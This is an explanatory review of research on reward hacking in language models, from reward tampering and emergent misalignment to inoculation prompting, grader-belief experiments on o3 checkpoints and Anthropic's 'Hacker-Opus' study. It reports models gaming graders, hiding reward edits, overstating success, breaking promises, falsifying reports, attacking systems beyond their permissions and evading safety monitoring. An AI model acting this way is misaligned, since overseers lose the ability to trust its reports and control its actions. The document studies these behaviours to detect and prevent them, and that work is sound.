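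The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and hid the change in seven of them. A model without the earlier training never changed its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance can't explain the difference. When the researchers trained the model to stop flattering, tampering became much rarer but did not disappear. Adding ordinary harmlessness training made no significant difference.

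The researchers made tampering easy by rewarding dishonesty on purpose, telling the model that it was in training and giving it a private place to plan. Turner takes the low rate of tampering as support for his view, since the model almost never edited a reward that was obviously editable. The experiment does show that a model rewarded for cheating can start to cheat in more serious ways that nobody rewarded, but the effect was very weak in the models of 2024.

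### Cheating in real programming environments

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic and Redwood Research, used more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, through synthetic documents or prompts, and then trained it on programming environments from Anthropic's production runs that were vulnerable to those tricks. The model learned to cheat. Around the time cheating became common, it also began to misbehave more on tests in ways the training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious requests and sabotaging safety research.

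Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. It may happen because the base model has learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to do other bad things, so training it to cheat also strengthens the other traits it associates with cheaters. Højmark and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task.

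Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

Cheating can spread to new settings and lead to other bad behavior even without reinforcement learning. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, researchers trained models to imitate examples of low-stakes reward hacking, each contained in a single reply. The models then cheated in more complicated settings, including a chess game, and some of their answers expressed hostility to people or described attempts to avoid deletion.

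One objection to MacDiarmid's experiment is that the researchers planted the knowledge of how to cheat. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues measured the effect of documents about cheating by themselves. They trained models on documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking but contained no examples of it. In their largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. When the documents instead described Claude as never reward hacking, the rate fell to 3.5%.

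Realistic later training removed the worst effects, such as overwriting a test, but some milder ones persisted. When models trained on the documents were later trained in a simple environment that encouraged cheating, they became more reward-seeking than the others, even though they had shown little sign of it before. So planted documents are unlikely to explain all the misbehaviour in MacDiarmid's experiment, but they may have influenced what the model learned from being rewarded for cheating. The objection is also weaker for future models, because the web already contains many discussions of AI systems that cheat.

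OpenAI ran some of MacDiarmid's tests on checkpoints (saved versions) of o3 from partway through reinforcement learning and saw no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. But o3 had very rarely succeeded at reward hacking in that part of its training, so the result doesn't show what would have happened if cheating had often been rewarded.

### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

A surprising remedy in MacDiarmid's experiment was inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that permits or even requests the unwanted behaviour, and leaves it out when people use the model. The model still learns to cheat during training, but its other behaviour changes less. This makes sense if cheating affects other behaviour through its association with bad character, because someone who uses a loophole with permission isn't being dishonest.

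*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) gives a more mechanical explanation, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a model's tendency to cheat, on a scale of 100, is 5 with an ordinary prompt and 80 with an inoculation prompt, which asks it to cheat. The grader rewards cheating, so training pushes the tendency to 100 under whichever prompt the developer uses. That is a rise of 95 with the ordinary prompt but only 20 with the inoculation prompt. If half of the smaller rise carries over to ordinary prompts, the model's tendency to cheat under them ends at 15 instead of 100.

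The same arithmetic applies to skills that the developer wants. If the model's programming skill starts at 20 under both prompts and training raises it to 100 with the added instruction, only half of the 80-point gain carries over to the ordinary prompt, where the model ends at 60. Wichers and colleagues keep the added instruction simple to help good behaviour carry over. They also recommend choosing the instruction that elicits the most unwanted behaviour before training, since measuring this takes little effort.

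Wording can matter a great deal. Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, studied models trained to write insecure code, which can make them misbehave more widely. Instructions that mentioned "malice" prevented nearly all of the wider misbehaviour, while those that mentioned being "evil" worked less well. The inoculated models still misbehaved under some other prompts, even one stating that they wrote secure code.

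*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reduces this leakage by leaving the instruction off a small set of clean examples, which show the model the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. This also preserved more of the desired traits, but a user could still get the unwanted behaviour by asking for it. The researchers could limit this by tying the unwanted behaviour to a password. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead labels the kind of evaluation behind each training signal, so the model can learn how weak feedback differs from what the developer wants. Its two experiments are deliberately small.

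### Changing what a model believes about its grader

It is hard to show that a model seeks reward, because a reward-seeking model and one that shares its designers' aims behave the same way when the grader rewards the right behaviour. The model's written reasoning is only partial evidence, since the model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues therefore change the model's belief about the grader and measure whether its behaviour changes.

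They begin with a choice that has no right answer, which is whether to build a list in Python with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop. A language model writes documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to comprehensions. It writes a matching set in which users prefer loops. Each set has about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens. The documents describe these preferences but never show an AI system acting on them, because a model trained on the documents might simply copy that behavior.

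The researchers train one copy of the model on both sets. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, so that the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers compare how often they use comprehensions:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops − rate when the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions

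If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users to the same extent would have rates of 30% and 80%, for a gap of −50 points. If a model wrote comprehensions 95% of the time in both cases, the gap would be zero, so a general tendency to write comprehensions doesn't count as reward-seeking.

The opposing preference is essential. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law, and changed its style to please them. A model might likewise adopt the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it.

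For most comparisons, the researchers convert each rate to log-odds before subtracting. A rise from 50% to 60% then counts the same as one from 98% to about 98.7%, since both multiply the odds by 1.5. This keeps a change in the model's preferences from looking small just because the feature was already very common.

### Checking the method

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role less well than the others. That is plausible,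 but someone testing an unfamiliar model would not have this background when interpreting the result.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research had independently trained to cheat by editing unit tests. After that training, the average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately noticed that gpt-oss-120b developed a stronger tendency to cheat than Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that these models had learned to follow graders' preferences in general, as well as to edit tests.

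### The o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve its abilities, before any safety training. They used three features of programming style, six pairings of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law) and both directions of preference, so they trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, or 144 in all.

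Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from early to late checkpoints. The gaps between pairs of other authorities changed much less, so the later checkpoints weren't simply more inclined to act on whatever they had read. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on a task that involved keeping a promise, but weaker and less certain on two other main sets.

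The task with the promise also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the job only by using it. This time, one copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other's said the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
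|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading those that favoured finishing. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty made the model much more honest, but its honesty apparently depended on the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

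This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking without anyone training for it. But it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and training extensively to get reliable results. If a new model shows no reward-seeking under this method, it may not be reward-seeking, or it may not have learned what the documents say.

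OpenAI trained o3 further before releasing it, with mixed results. In the falsification test, OpenAI found that metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples before this training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have come to act well for better reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

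### Hacker-Opus

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a much larger experiment. Its researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments where they knew it could cheat. They named the resulting model Hacker-Opus and considered it a plausible example of what the company's normal training might produce without its work to prevent and detect reward hacking.

Hacker-Opus learned to cheat, and it also did much worse things to get a high score. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it tried to obtain an answer key by attacking systems it had no permission to touch, including some it had described as real. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, give dangerous advice to satisfy a grader, and evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat. In one simulation, it carried out an attack even after finding notes from an earlier agent that had considered one and decided against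 it on ethical grounds. The checkpoint it started from never made an unauthorised attack.

Hacker-Opus appeared to behave well when there was no clear grader or when misbehaviour would not bring a high reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. Its written reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader. Its misbehaviour was narrower than in MacDiarmid's experiment, where it spread to sabotage and other acts that would not have raised the score.

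Hacker-Opus's good behaviour when no grader is present is only partly reassuring, because it makes the problem hard to find. The researchers say ordinary behavioural tests would hardly reveal that anything was wrong with the model. A developer would need tests in which cheating brings a visible benefit, or methods for examining the network's internals.

Anthropic's researchers modelled some of the simulations on real incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, and tentatively conclude that rewarded cheating is a plausible contributor to such incidents. The starting checkpoint never attacked anyone without permission, which supports this conclusion. But comparing a model with its starting checkpoint can't separate the effect of rewarded cheating from the effect of so much additional training. To do that, researchers would need to compare the model with a copy trained for just as long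 in repaired environments.

The researchers also chose environments they knew were vulnerable to cheating. Anthropic's April review flagged only a small minority of its normal training environments, so Hacker-Opus had far more opportunity to earn rewards by cheating than a model in an ordinary run. Nobody has shown how the damage depends on the amount of cheating. The damage could be roughly proportional, or a modest amount of cheating might be enough to teach a model that the score matters most.

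### Habit or pursuit?

A model that keeps cheating may be pursuing reward, or it may have acquired many separate habits that earned reward in the past. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls these flexible reward-pursuit and reward-instilled reflexes, and argues that many faults in everyday use look like reflexes. For example, a model may keep overstating its success even after the user has made clear that this is unwelcome and the model has agreed. A model trying to please the user, or even a careless judge, should be able to adjust.

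The contrastive experiments show that models, unlike a fixed reflex, can adjust when their beliefs about the grader change. The essay accepts this, and the two findings are compatible because a model might pursue reward flexibly in tasks that resemble its training and fall back on old habits elsewhere. Hacker-Opus behaved well without a grader, which suggests that context matters in this way.

Evidence from inside models also suggests that cheating is more than a habit. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to cheat in. When researchers weakened the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. Redwood Research's *Towards understanding score-seeking in LLMs* (2026) similarly says that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to reward-hack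 because it increases their score.

It is harder to tell why a model wants a high score. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers current models more likely to want the grader's approval for its own sake than as part of a longer plan. OpenAI warns that the two motives may be hard to distinguish. The difference matters because a model that wants approval for its own sake has a reason to behave well as long as a good grader is present, while one that seeks approval only to avoid modification loses that reason once the grader can no longer affect it.

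Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on the current task, and argues that several similar motives are at least as plausible. For example, an AI might care about being chosen for deployment. Such a model could turn down an obvious chance to cheat in a test, because getting caught might reduce its chance of being deployed by more than the extra reward would increase it.

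### Rewarding good behaviour

The effects of rewarding good behaviour might spread, as those of rewarding bad behaviour can. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote realistic conversations in which it was difficult to show traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare. For example, a conversation might tempt the model to overstate a scientific conclusion. They mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and amount of computation.

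The model with the added material did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking. The benchmarks overlap in what they measure, so this is weaker evidence than 44 independent successes would be. Two experiments in which the researchers restricted the subject matter provide stronger evidence. When they used only conversations about health, the model also improved on tests of honesty and reward hacking outside health. When they left out health and science, it still improved on unseen health questions, which were marked with rubrics written by physicians.

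The improvement also persisted when researchers tried to induce bad behaviour. Prompts to adopt a harmful character affected the model with the beneficial training less than the comparison model, while prompts asking for helpful health advice worked equally well on both. In another test, the researchers deliberately trained models to give bad medical advice. A model with the beneficial training became somewhat worse on health questions, but the training led to much less misbehaviour of other kinds than in the comparison model. However, the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so part of the resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general.

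These results are consistent with the idea that training strengthens a broad character as well as the particular behaviour it rewards. But a reward-seeking model could produce some of the same results by learning that graders reward honesty and acting honestly whenever it suspects a grader is present. Højmark's method could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could give two copies of the beneficially trained model opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards honesty, then test whether both still keep their promises.
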